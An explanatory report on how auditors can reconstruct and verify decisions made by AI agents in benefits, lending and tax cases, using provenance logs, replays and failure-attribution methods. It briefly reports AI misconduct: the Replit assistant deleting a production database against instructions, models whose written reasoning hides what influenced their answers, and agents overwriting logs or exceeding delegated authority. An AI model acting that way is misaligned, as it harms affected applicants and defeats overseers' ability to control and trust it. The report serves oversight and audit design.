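- *wasGeneratedBy*, from an entity to the activity that produced it
- *wasAssociatedWith*, from an activity to the agent responsible for it
- *actedOnBehalfOf*, from one agent to another whose authority it had

The housing case then becomes a small graph:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusal | wasGeneratedBy | Decision step |
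| Decision step | used | Summary |
| Decision step | used | Income limit |
| Summary | wasGeneratedBy | Reading step |
| Reading step | used | Payslip |
| Reading step | wasAssociatedWith | Reading agent |
| Reading agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Benefits officer |

An auditor can get from the refusal to the payslip in four steps:

1. The proposed refusal *wasGeneratedBy* the decision step.
2. The decision step *used* the summary and the income limit.
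3. The summary *wasGeneratedBy* the reading step. The graph does not record where the limit came from, so that branch ends.
4. The reading step *used* the payslip.

SPARQL, a query language for such graphs, can express this as one path, `prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used/prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used`, which returns the payslip. Auditors rarely know the number of steps in advance, so `(prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+` is more practical. It follows the pair of relations for as many steps as the graph contains and returns the summary, the limit and the payslip.

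The query finds documents, but the auditor still has to compare the summary with the payslip to find mistakes. It also won't return the employer's letter, which never reached the model.

If the reading step had ten input documents, the query returns all ten, because *used* records which documents the model received, not which ones it relied on. PROV's *wasDerivedFrom* relation could link the summary directly to the payslip, but the software would first have to determine which document the figure came from.

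### Six systems, seven properties

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, May 2026), a pilot study, tested how much of an agent's decision an investigator could recover from the traces of six systems. Four are products for building or monitoring agents: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, OpenAI's Agents software and Google's Vertex Agent Engine, which exports its traces in OpenTelemetry's format. The other two are the tool-use feature of Anthropic's Claude models and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools.

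The traces differ a good deal in form. OpenAI's software records model calls, tool calls and hand-offs as separate typed spans unless a developer turns tracing off. Claude's tool calls and results are in the message history, so an investigator has to read through the conversation to find them. MCP creates one record per message rather than one per step.

Solozobov ran a program of his own, the Decision Trace Reconstructor, on one example trace for each system. The program puts the records in order, groups them into decisions and looks for evidence of seven properties. It gives each property one of four grades. "Full" means that the evidence is there and complete, and "partial" that it is split or incomplete. "Missing" means that the trace has no record of the required kind. "Opaque" means that the evidence exists in principle but outsiders can't inspect it. (Solozobov's own terms are fully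 fillable, partially fillable, structurally unfillable and opaque.)

| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Claude | OpenAI | Vertex | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (what the agent worked from) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis (which rule applied) | Full | Full | Missing | Full | Missing | Missing |
| Operator identity (who was behind the agent) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing |
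| Authorization envelope (what the agent was allowed to do) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Missing | Full |
| Reasoning trace (the model's deliberation) | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Output action (what the agent did) | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Post-condition state (what was different afterwards) | Full | Missing | Full | Full | Missing | Partial |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

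Each system's completeness score is the sum of its grades divided by seven, with a full grade counted as 1, a partial grade as ½ and any other grade as 0. Bedrock gets 6/7, or 85.7%. Vertex has three full grades and MCP has two full and two partial ones, so both get 3/7.

LangSmith and Claude both score 71.4%, but what the Claude example lacks matters more to an auditor. The LangSmith example lacks the state afterwards, which for a refused application is the stored refusal, and the auditor already has that from the case file. The Claude example lacks the policy, so the auditor can't tell which version of the income limit the agent applied.

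All six traces show what the agent did but not the reasoning behind it. This gap depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Amazon describes its traces as a way to follow an agent's "step-by-step reasoning process", but Solozobov counts only the model's own deliberation as reasoning, and graded Amazon's records of routing and tool selection as opaque. No system scored any points for reasoning, so 85.7% was in effect the maximum score.

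An auditor can also find some errors despite the reasoning gap. In the housing case, the auditor can find the error by comparing the payslip with the summary, without knowing why the model added the two payments together. The gap is more serious when a model weighs several correct facts and recommends a refusal, because there may be no wrong figure to find.

Solozobov also applied his program to a real incident from July 2025, in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to make such changes. The program could fully recover what the assistant did and for whom from public reports, but not which policy applied or what the assistant was authorised to do. The incident scored 42.9%.

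Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that anyone who has a trace can reconstruct the decision. The example traces support him on this narrow point, since each lacks at least one property.

### How far to trust the grades

The scores are weak evidence about the six products. Solozobov designed the list of properties, wrote the program and was the only person to classify the results. The traces are invented examples, one per system, that come with his program to show that it can read each format.

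The Bedrock example earned a full grade for policy basis because whoever wrote the trace included a step that names "refund-policy-v3" as the active policy. Solozobov says the grade would have been "missing" without that step. The three-to-three split on policy basis therefore reflects what the examples contain as well as what the products can record.

The Vertex example has a similar problem. It got a full grade for inputs, although OpenTelemetry does not record them by default. Either the example represents a system in which a developer has switched on content capture, or the program counts less than the full prompt as evidence. A real system with default settings could get a lower grade.

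Solozobov acknowledges most of this. He doesn't rank the products, and he says that real traces could score higher than his examples if developers had added more detail, or lower if someone had removed sensitive content. He has published the files with checksums, so others can confirm that his tables match the program's output, but not that the grades are sensible. His planned follow-up will use two annotators and 20 to 50 production traces per system. A test by someone who had no part in designing the scoring would be stronger still.

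### A record made for auditors

An organisation could have its software write a record specifically for audits, instead of recovering a decision from an engineer's trace. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), a September preprint, proposes a system that does this. The system takes a goal, lists possible ways to achieve it, removes those that violate a policy and picks the best of the rest. It keeps a "decision artifact" showing the options it considered, those it rejected and the reasons.

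Chernov compared this record with an admission log from Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of computers. An admission controller checks one proposed change against a set of rules and accepts or rejects it. For each record, he determined whether an auditor could answer six questions from it alone:

| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
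| Which option did it choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

All six questions could be answered with Chernov's prototype and two with the admission controller's log, but Chernov wrote the questions and tested his prototype on only ten decisions. Three of the questions are about choosing between options, which an admission controller never does. He acknowledges that the log failed because it holds only a single proposal and a verdict.

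Chernov considers the strongest question to be whether the decision can be re-derived. For each case, he picked the highest-ranked recorded option that had passed the policy check, and it matched the system's choice in all ten. He concludes that an auditor can verify a decision without the policies or the original inputs.

That claim is too strong, because the check shows only that the choice is consistent with the recorded policy results. If the system had applied a policy wrongly, the auditor would re-derive the same wrong choice. The refused housing allowance would also pass a test like this, even though the summary was false.

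The prototype's record is also incomplete, despite its score. Chernov's design calls for seven kinds of content, but the example he shows has three in full, three in part, and nothing on the circumstances at the time of the decision. The record is still enough to answer all six questions because none of them is about the information the system received, which is where an auditor would have to look for the misread payslip. The tested decisions were also based on fixed rules, not on a language model's reading of documents.

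Chernov's method is better than Solozobov's in one respect, because he took the policies and the correct verdicts from a public library written by other people. At first his prototype agreed with only 37 of the 42 verdicts. The five mismatches were due to a kind of exemption that his rules couldn't express, and after he fixed this, the prototype agreed with all 42. He might never have found the problem using examples he had written himself.

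Recording the alternatives an agent generated would help an auditor examine a rejected application. A benefits agent might be able to propose approval, refusal or a request for more documents. If the record showed that the agent never included a question about the 400 euros among its options, the auditor would have found a weakness that does not appear in the summary or the letter.

### Whose name is in the log

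Log entries showing that the benefits officer opened the payslip at 9:42 and approved the refusal at 9:44 are good evidence only if the officer was using the account. If an agent works under the officer's login, the log can contain the same two lines even though no one saw the payslip. The test for Cigna's doctors would fail in the same way, because an agent could open 150 patient files in a doctor's name before she signed the denials.

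A shared account causes a different problem. If every agent in the benefits office logs in as "benefits-service", an auditor can tell software from people, but can't tell from the log which agent wrote the summary or which employee started that agent. In PROV terms, *wasAssociatedWith* leads to the shared account, and no *actedOnBehalfOf* relation leads any further.

Solozobov's pilot would probably not detect either problem. His program found an operator identity in five of the six examples, but it looks for evidence of an identity in the trace and can't verify who was actually operating the system.

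The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on this. In a February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose ways for access systems to "distinguish between agent and human identities". They want to link each action to the agent that performed it, and each agent to the user who delegated the task. The entry at 9:42 could then read "reading agent, version 3, for Officer Weber, opened payslip". They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from.

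The paper contains more questions than answers so far. Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an action to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. They plan to build on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

The project would focus on agents inside organisations, and its examples include "generating decision recommendations". It leaves out retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages and adds them to the model's prompt. A city could easily build a system that reads applications this way, and the project's guidance would not be written for it.

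The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November 2026 about the feedback and NIST's next steps.

Separate identities are of limited use if agents can write or change their own log entries. Chernov suggests storing decision records so that any later change is detectable. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a layer of software between the agents and their tools that controls what passes through and generates the audit records itself. If the city's reading agent claimed to have checked the employer's letter, an auditor could look in that layer's log to see whether the agent had ever requested the file.

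## Running the decision again and finding the step that failed

A complete log shows what an agent did, but not whether it would do the same again or which step caused a wrong result. An auditor can rerun the recorded step, or use software to identify the failed step from the log. Both approaches do well on faults that researchers planted, but the evidence on faults that arise naturally is much weaker.

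### Two approvals that only look the same

*DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two invented runs of a purchasing agent that can't be told apart by their results, since both end in APPROVE. In the first, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, gets an answer from the budget system and sends its recommendation to a manager with the authority to approve it. In the second, the warning is out of date, the budget system doesn't answer in time, and an informal override produces the approval.

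DNative-Twin stores each decision as a graph. Like the W3C's provenance graphs, it links a result to the material and activities that produced it. It also records who had the authority to act on a recommendation and what happened afterwards. The system can then rerun the decision in a digital twin, an isolated copy of the original environment.

The graph records a recommendation separately from its approval, which Pang and colleagues call a commitment. If a reviewer rejects the recommendation, the graph records a review but no commitment.

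When the benefits officer signs the agent's proposed refusal, the refusal is a commitment like any other. But if the agent recommends paying the allowance and the officer disagrees, the graph may end with a review, even though the applicant gets a refusal letter. The city would have to record that refusal as a separate decision.

### A test of reconstructability

Pang and colleagues call a decision reconstructable if its graph passes three checks. In simplified notation, for an approved action *a*:

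Recon(*a*) = Antecedents(*a*) ∧ Outcome(*a*) ∧ Constraints(*a*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failed check is enough to fail the test.

- *Antecedents* holds if someone following the links backwards from *a* can reach at least one record of every required kind.
- *Outcome* holds if the graph contains the result of the action or marks it as pending.
- *Constraints* holds if the records satisfy all the declared conditions, for example on dates, versions and required reviews.

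The shortest list of antecedents has six entries: the request, a piece of evidence, a policy rule or other item of knowledge, an agent or tool call, an authorised person or system, and the grant of authority. The constraints also cover whether a rule applied to the case. For example, a purchasing rule that covers only small orders can be in force and still be the wrong rule for a large order.

The refused housing allowance could also pass this test, even though the income in the summary was wrong. Pang and colleagues accept that correctness and fairness each need their own evidence.

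The shortest list also has a gap, because either an agent or a tool call is enough to meet its fourth entry. A graph that names the reading agent but omits its request for the payslip would meet that entry. An organisation whose agents use tools should require both the agent and the tool call.

### Stored tool results or a fresh run

Before running a decision again, the auditor has to decide what the tools should return. DNative-Twin can reuse the stored answers, call a read-only copy of each tool, or simulate a chosen answer or failure. In each case, the replay has no authority to act outside its own environment, because otherwise it could place a second order or send the applicant another refusal.

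| Tool results | If the result matches | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at the time | The recorded conditions can produce this result, which may still be wrong | The model's output varies, or the record omits something that mattered |
| Fetched again | Any changes since then did not alter the result in this run | The data, the tools, the model or chance may be responsible |
| Simulated by the auditor | The simulated change made no difference in this run | The change may matter, but the auditor needs more runs to rule out chance |

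If the auditor gives the city's model the stored payslip text and gets 2,250 euros again, the model probably misreads other payslips with holiday payments too, and the city should look for them. If the replay gives 1,850, the city still refused the applicant based on 2,250 and can't use the new result to defend that refusal.

A match says nothing about whether the answer is correct. Running the faulty Arkansas software again would not have exposed its mistake.

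If the applicant has replaced her payslip since March, the tool may return the new file in a fresh run, and the agent may recommend approval. That result would help the city decide an application today, but it wouldn't explain the refusal in March. Pang and colleagues found the same problem in their tests. All three ways of handling tools agreed while the budget and supplier data stayed the same. After the data changed, a replay with stored answers still used the old data, while a fresh call revealed the change.

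### Why a model may not repeat its answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the city's model reads the payslip correctly as 1,850 euros in 70% of runs and wrongly as 2,250 in the other 30%, a single replay will probably give the right figure. The chance that five replays all do is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A few correct replays therefore don't prove that the original error was rare.

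Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. The output should then be the same every time, but it often isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

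The differences come from rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 after each addition. Adding the 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds up to 1,010.

A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added during the calculation. The number of other people using the server can therefore slightly shift the probabilities of the tokens. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift is enough to change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

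Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions stays the same whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but processing was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after the researchers had improved one of the slower calculations. That delay seems acceptable for a decision on a housing allowance.

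Only whoever runs the server can apply the remedy, so a city that rents a model has to ask its supplier to do it. Different hardware or a different software version can also change the numbers. If the supplier has retired the version that read the payslip, the auditor can only test its successor, which may read payslips better or worse.

Pang and colleagues tested how often two commercial models, DeepSeek and Kimi, repeated their answers when called five times on each case from a public log of business travel permits. The exact-repeat rate for DeepSeek was 0.70 in a first trial of 20 cases and 0.87 in a larger trial of 100. For Kimi it was 0.96. Between 82% and 98% of the answers matched the recorded baseline label. The suppliers imposed different sampling settings, so these figures don't show which model is more stable.

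An auditor should compare the facts and recommendations in two outputs and ignore differences in wording. If one output says Feynman was born in Queens and the other says New York City, both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. A difference between 1,850 and 2,250 euros matters because it determines whether someone gets an allowance.

### Forty timeouts that looked harmless

When a replay takes a different path from the original, DNative-Twin labels the difference benign if the required evidence, policy, authority and other conditions stay the same, and material if one of them changes. A difference is critical if it breaks a mandatory rule, such as a required review. If there is too little information to choose among these labels, the correct label is "unresolved".

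Pang and colleagues tested these judgements with planted faults. They took real cases from the travel permit log and added information that such logs lack, including prompts, tool settings and grants of authority. When they removed the policies they had added, the score for tracing a decision to a policy fell from 1.0 to 0.

In one experiment, researchers planted seven kinds of change in each of 40 cases, making 280 instances. One kind was a tool timeout with unknown consequences. A detector that used only the graph labelled all 40 timeouts benign. The graph did not contain the state of the tool, so it looked the same whether or not the tool had answered.

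A separate experiment tested what further information would help. It used 300 planted instances, of which the detector should have labelled 90 unresolved. Recall is the share of those 90 that it labelled correctly.

| Information available to the detector | Unresolved instances found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Graph and replay conditions, including the state of the tools | 60 of 90 | 0.667 |
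| Graph, replay conditions and verification results | 90 of 90 | 1.0 |

These figures show which information the detector needed, but not how well it would work in a benefit office. The researchers planted the verification results along with the faults, so in the last row the detector received the result of a check that somebody would have to do in practice. The round numbers also suggest that it always recognised two kinds of fault and always missed a third kind, and real faults are unlikely to be so regular.

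None of the 300 instances was critical, because the planned critical fault required a request above 50,000 and the 30 cases included no request that large. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the system would catch a skipped review or an approval without authority.

In another test, the detector missed small changes near a threshold. The researchers made 42 changes that should have affected a decision, and the detector found 36. The six it missed all raised an amount from 50,000 to 50,001, just over the limit at which the rule changed. The detector raised an alert only at 55,000. As with the Arkansas care groups, a small difference near a limit can change the outcome, so an auditor should test values on both sides of it.

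The system should store failed tool calls as carefully as successful ones. If the city's agent requests the employer's letter and gets no response, a record that omits the failed request looks just like the record of an application with no letter.

### Naming the agent and the step

Finding the faulty step in a hundred-step agent log takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer practical questions. The task is to identify the agent responsible for the failure and its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

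Three experts needed about 84 hours in total to label the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The benchmark's correct answers are the experts' careful judgements, which nobody confirmed by correcting each step and running the system again.

In 2025, the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure was to show a language model the entire log, which was right 53.5% of the time on average. The best method for finding the step was to show the model one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it reported. That was right 14.2% of the time on average, barely better than the 12% or so that random guessing would achieve.

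Naming the agent that failed is easier than naming the step, because one agent usually takes many steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The housing case has only two agents, so a random guess would name the right one half the time.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report much better results on the same benchmark. Their method traces the information behind the wrong final answer backwards, then works forwards to find where an error entered and whether a later step corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then chooses among at most four suspects by judging whether correcting each one would have made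 the task succeed. The method identified the right step in 50.0% of the failures from automatically generated teams and 32.8% of those from a hand-built system. It identified the right agent in 66.7% and 74.1% of them, respectively.

Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures, complete logs and working copies of the systems. Their standard method found the right step 17% of the time when given only outputs, 30% when also given inputs and details of the system's set-up, and 33% when it could also rerun suspected steps. Many systems leave inputs out of their traces by default, which would make the failed step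 much harder to find.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) got the highest score, in *RecordRoute*, by training a simple program to rank the steps of a failed run by the words and word fragments in each step. The program identified the exact faulty step in 90.9% of the failures in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. But those failures are artificial. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's builders took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. The labels are reliable because the builders know where they put each error, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. The same program did far worse on natural failures.

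| Source | Failures | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Natural, Who&When | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Natural, Who&When, hand-built system | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Natural, Who&When, generated teams | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Natural, TraceElephant, with new runs | 33.3%, or 27.6% without the correct answer |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural, TraceElephant | 27.1% |
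| Duan and colleagues | Natural, from Who&When | 37.5% |
| Duan and colleagues | Planted, Who&When Pro | 90.9% |

Two further results make the 90.9% less impressive. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the logs, the program still found 86.8% of the planted errors, so it may partly have learned what an inserted error looks like. On agent software it had not been trained on, it was right 49.0% of the time, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have scored by always blaming the last step.

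These tools are still useful for deciding where to look first. On the natural failures from Who&When, the program ranked the step that failed among its top three candidates in 78% of cases. An auditor can save time by reading those three steps first, then reading the rest if none of the three is at fault.

The benchmarks also define the cause differently. In the housing case, the earliest decisive error is the summary, so Who&When would attribute the failure to the reading agent. TraceElephant attributes the failure to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under that rule, the decisive failure would be the approval if the city required its officer to compare the summary with the payslip. An auditor should report both the faulty summary and the missed check, since the city has to fix both.

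Sometimes no agent made a mistake. *TRACE* (2026) includes a planted fault in which an agent works from an outdated instruction file and uses the standard payment route for invoices under $50,000. The current limit is $25,000, so an invoice for $45,000 skips the procurement department. Because the agent followed its instructions, the auditor has to trace the error back to the file and whoever should have updated it.

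All these methods also start from a run already known to have failed. An auditor with a refusal letter often doesn't know whether the refusal was wrong, and a tool built to find the failed step will flag one even if the decision was correct.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that confirming a suspected step caused a failure requires correcting it and running the remaining steps again. In the housing case, the auditor would change 2,250 to 1,850 in the summary, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the second agent. If the agent now consistently proposes approval over several runs, the wrong figure caused the refusal.

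### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an organisation can store that text with the decision. Reading the text is much easier than running dozens of replays, but the text can leave out what changed the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported this choice but almost never mentioned the pattern.

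*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where a model switched to the answer in the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may not hold for the systems organisations use now.

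In both experiments, the researchers knew what had influenced the answer because they had changed the input and compared the results. An auditor can do the same. Suppose an agent recommends refusing an applicant. Its stored reasoning mentions only her irregular income, but its input also included her country of birth. The auditor runs the step 100 times with the original input and 100 times with only the country changed. If the agent recommends refusal in 60 of the original runs and 30 of the changed ones, the country affected the recommendation, even though the stored reasoning doesn't mention it.

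Stored reasoning is more useful when it reveals a problem. If it shows that the agent added a holiday payment to monthly income, the auditor can search for the same error in other files. But the auditor still has to test whether country of birth affected the decision, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

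## A loan rejection worked through: what the workflow must record

An auditor can rerun a step or test an agent's stored reasoning only if the organisation saved the right material on the day of the decision. Tracing a single rejection is enough to identify that material.

The following case is invented. A man applies to a bank for a car loan. His payslip shows a monthly income of 4,200 euros, and his debts, including the new loan, would cost him 1,050 euros a month. The bank rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. His ratio is 1,050 / 4,200, or 25%, so he should get the loan. But the bank's reading agent, which uses a language model, records his income as 2,400 euros. The ratio becomes 1,050 / 2,400, or 43.75%. The software recommends rejection, and a credit officer called Brandt confirms it.

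With payments of 1,050 euros, any income below 2,625 euros puts the ratio over the limit. If the agent had written 4,020 instead, the ratio would have been about 26%. The man would have got his loan, and probably nobody would have noticed the mistake.

### The trace with poor records

Suppose the man complains in April and the bank can find only these records:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Letter, 9 March | "Your debt payments are too high in relation to your income." |
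| Loan system | Application 58213; rejected 9 March; reason code R7 (debt ratio); user "credit-service" |
| Agent log | 9 March, 10:14; conversation 9f2; model "latest"; 1,312 tokens in, 85 out; no errors |
| Policy folder | Lending policy, current version |
| Document folder | payslip.pdf, last saved 2 April |

The auditor matches the letter to application 58213 by name and date, and the reason code agrees with the letter. But "credit-service" is a shared account, so the auditor can't tell whether a person reviewed the case. The auditor also can't trace the application into the agent step, because the agent log contains no application numbers and the agent had 14 conversations between 10:00 and 10:30 that morning. Even if the auditor guessed the right conversation, its log entry would show only how much text went in and out.

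The auditor can still open the payslip, calculate a ratio of 25% and suspect that the rejection was wrong. But the man uploaded a new payslip on 2 April, and the folder keeps only the latest file. The bank could claim that the earlier payslip showed a lower income. Or the software may have counted his debts twice, which would give a ratio of 50%, or applied an older limit of 20%. The surviving records fit all of these explanations. The bank might give him the loan to end the dispute without ever learning that its agent misreads payslips.

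### The trace with good records

In a better workflow, every entry carries the number 58213 and names the earlier entries it relied on. These are the entries for 9 March:

| Entry | Time | What happened | Who or what acted | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:58:40 | Upload of a one-page payslip | Applicant | Original file |
| 2 | 10:14:03 | Document tool returns "monthly pay 4,200.00"; page 1 of 1 | Reading agent | Full text |
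| 3 | 10:14:05 | Request for recent salary payments into his account; no answer after 30 seconds | Reading agent | Request and error |
| 4 | 10:14:37 | Payslip text goes in; "monthly income 2,400" comes out | Reading agent; model 5.1, prompt 12 | Full input and output |
| 5 | 10:14:38 | 1,050 / 2,400 = 43.75%, above 40% | Rule program; policy 7.2 | Values and rule text |
| 6 | 10:14:38 | Recommendation to reject | Rule program; may only recommend | Recommendation |
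| 7 | 11:31:06 | Screen shows the income, ratio and recommendation; payslip link not opened | Brandt | Copy of the screen |
| 8 | 11:31:20 | Approval of the rejection | Brandt; may decide loans up to 30,000 euros | Sign-off |
| 9 | 11:32:00 | Letter goes out | Mail program | Letter |

The auditor starts with the letter and works backwards. Brandt had the authority to reject the application, but approved the rejection after 14 seconds without opening the payslip. The calculation follows the policy in force that day. The income of 2,400 euros comes from entry 4, where the input was 4,200. Entry 2 shows that the document tool read the payslip correctly, so the model made the mistake.

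Entry 3 shows that the account service did not respond and the agent carried on without the salary payments, which would have exposed the wrong income. Besides the misreading, the bank should fix this missed income check and Brandt's screen, since either safeguard could have prevented the rejection.

The bank can now check whether other applicants were affected. It can search for every case that used model 5.1 with prompt 12 and compare the income in the payslip text with the income the model wrote. It should include approved loans, because the opposite mistake, reading 2,400 as 4,200, could give someone a loan they can't afford.

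### What each record prevents

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| One case number on every entry | The auditor can't tell which agent run belongs to the rejection |
| Copies of the model's input and the source documents | A new payslip replaces the old one, and the auditor can't tell whether the model misread it |
| Versions of the model, prompt and policy | The bank can't find other cases with the same fault or check which limit applied |
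| Tool results, including failures | A check that never ran looks like one that found nothing wrong |
| Separate entries for recommendation and approval | The auditor can't tell whether a person made, changed or merely confirmed the decision |
| What the reviewer saw | A complete file gives the false impression that Brandt read the payslip |
| Who acted, and under what authority | An agent's action looks like an officer's |
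| Storage the agent can't alter | The agent can overwrite the only evidence of what it did |

The case number matters even more when several agents work on one application. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that planning and deliberation are then spread over many agents and hand-offs, so no single log contains the whole chain. A shared case number at least lets the auditor gather the separate logs.

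Some of those pieces may belong to other companies. The model's supplier knows exactly which version answered the request, and the cloud provider knows which accounts opened the stored files. Only the bank can record Brandt's screen and sign-off. The bank should therefore agree with its suppliers in advance what each will log and how long it will keep the logs. The bank can give them a random reference instead of the case number, so that their logs don't identify the applicant, and keep the key that links the two.

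Versions also help the auditor judge how much a second check was worth. Suppose the bank had asked another agent to read the payslip, and that agent used the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula from reliability engineering to this problem. Let *γ* be the chance that something the agents share makes both of them fail, and *q* the chance that each fails for a reason of its own. The chance that both fail is

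*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*²

With invented values of 2% for *γ* and 1% for *q*, each agent misreads about 298 of every 10,000 payslips, and both misread about 201. Two unrelated agents with the same individual error rate would both misread only about 9. Real agents are never completely unrelated, because a blurred scan is hard for any model to read. Still, a "second agent agrees" entry is weak evidence unless it also identifies the second agent's model.

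### Who had the authority to act

A loan officer may delegate work to an agent, which may delegate part of it to another agent. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes recording the whole chain of delegation and allowing each agent to do only what every person and agent above it in the chain is also allowed to do.

Suppose Brandt may read files, recommend outcomes and decide. Brandt starts a main agent that may read and recommend, and this agent starts the reading agent, which may only read. The reading agent's authority is what all three sets of permissions have in common:

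{read, recommend, decide} ∩ {read, recommend} ∩ {read} = {read}

If the log shows that the reading agent approved a rejection, the auditor can immediately see that the agent exceeded its authority. The auditor could not see this from a log that named only Brandt.

The design is a proposal, not a standard. Tallam tested the part that checks permissions and writes the records, but not the full system with working agents. The design also can't prevent the mistake in the loan case, because the reading agent had permission to read the payslip but misread it.

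### Why the officer's memory is not enough

The auditor could ask Brandt in April what was on the screen and why the rejection seemed right. But an experiment by researchers connected with the AI company Anthropic suggests Brandt's answer might leave out the agent's influence.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At several points the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and the agent made the best honest case for one of them, picked by coin flip. The analysts chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

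The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, so their accounts had some value. The questions they faced also had no single right answer, whereas anyone can see from the payslip that the man earns 4,200 euros. But if Brandt says in April that the income was too low for the loan, that may only repeat what the screen showed in March. A copy of the screen shows the auditor where the idea came from.

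### What the agent leaves out

Brandt could have opened the payslip with one click. A reviewer has a harder task if an agent also decides what goes into the file.

The IRS, the US tax agency, is testing an agent of this kind. Its existing models flag unusual tax returns, which the agency compares with other data to find likely fraud or identity theft. Jim Clifford, the official responsible for this work, described the next step in November 2026, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. When a taxpayer replies to the agency, he wants the agent to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand it to an employee for a decision. He said people would always make the judgements, and gave no date for introducing the tool.

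Having an AI agent sort and read the documents could shorten the wait for honest taxpayers, but an employee who gets only the finished case can't notice that a letter is missing. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, gives an invented example in which the IRS holds a woman's tax return to check her identity. She writes that she has moved, and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent summarises all this as "address documents provided". The employee reads the summary and keeps the hold in place, and the woman can't tell whether anyone saw her employer's letter.

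FedScoop does not report whether IRS employees will get the original pages along with the summary. They should, and the agency should also keep a list of every document that arrived, noting whether the agent opened it and used it in the case. If the agent opened only three of four documents, the employee can see from the list which one to read before deciding. The letter to the taxpayer could include the same list, so she can object if something is missing.

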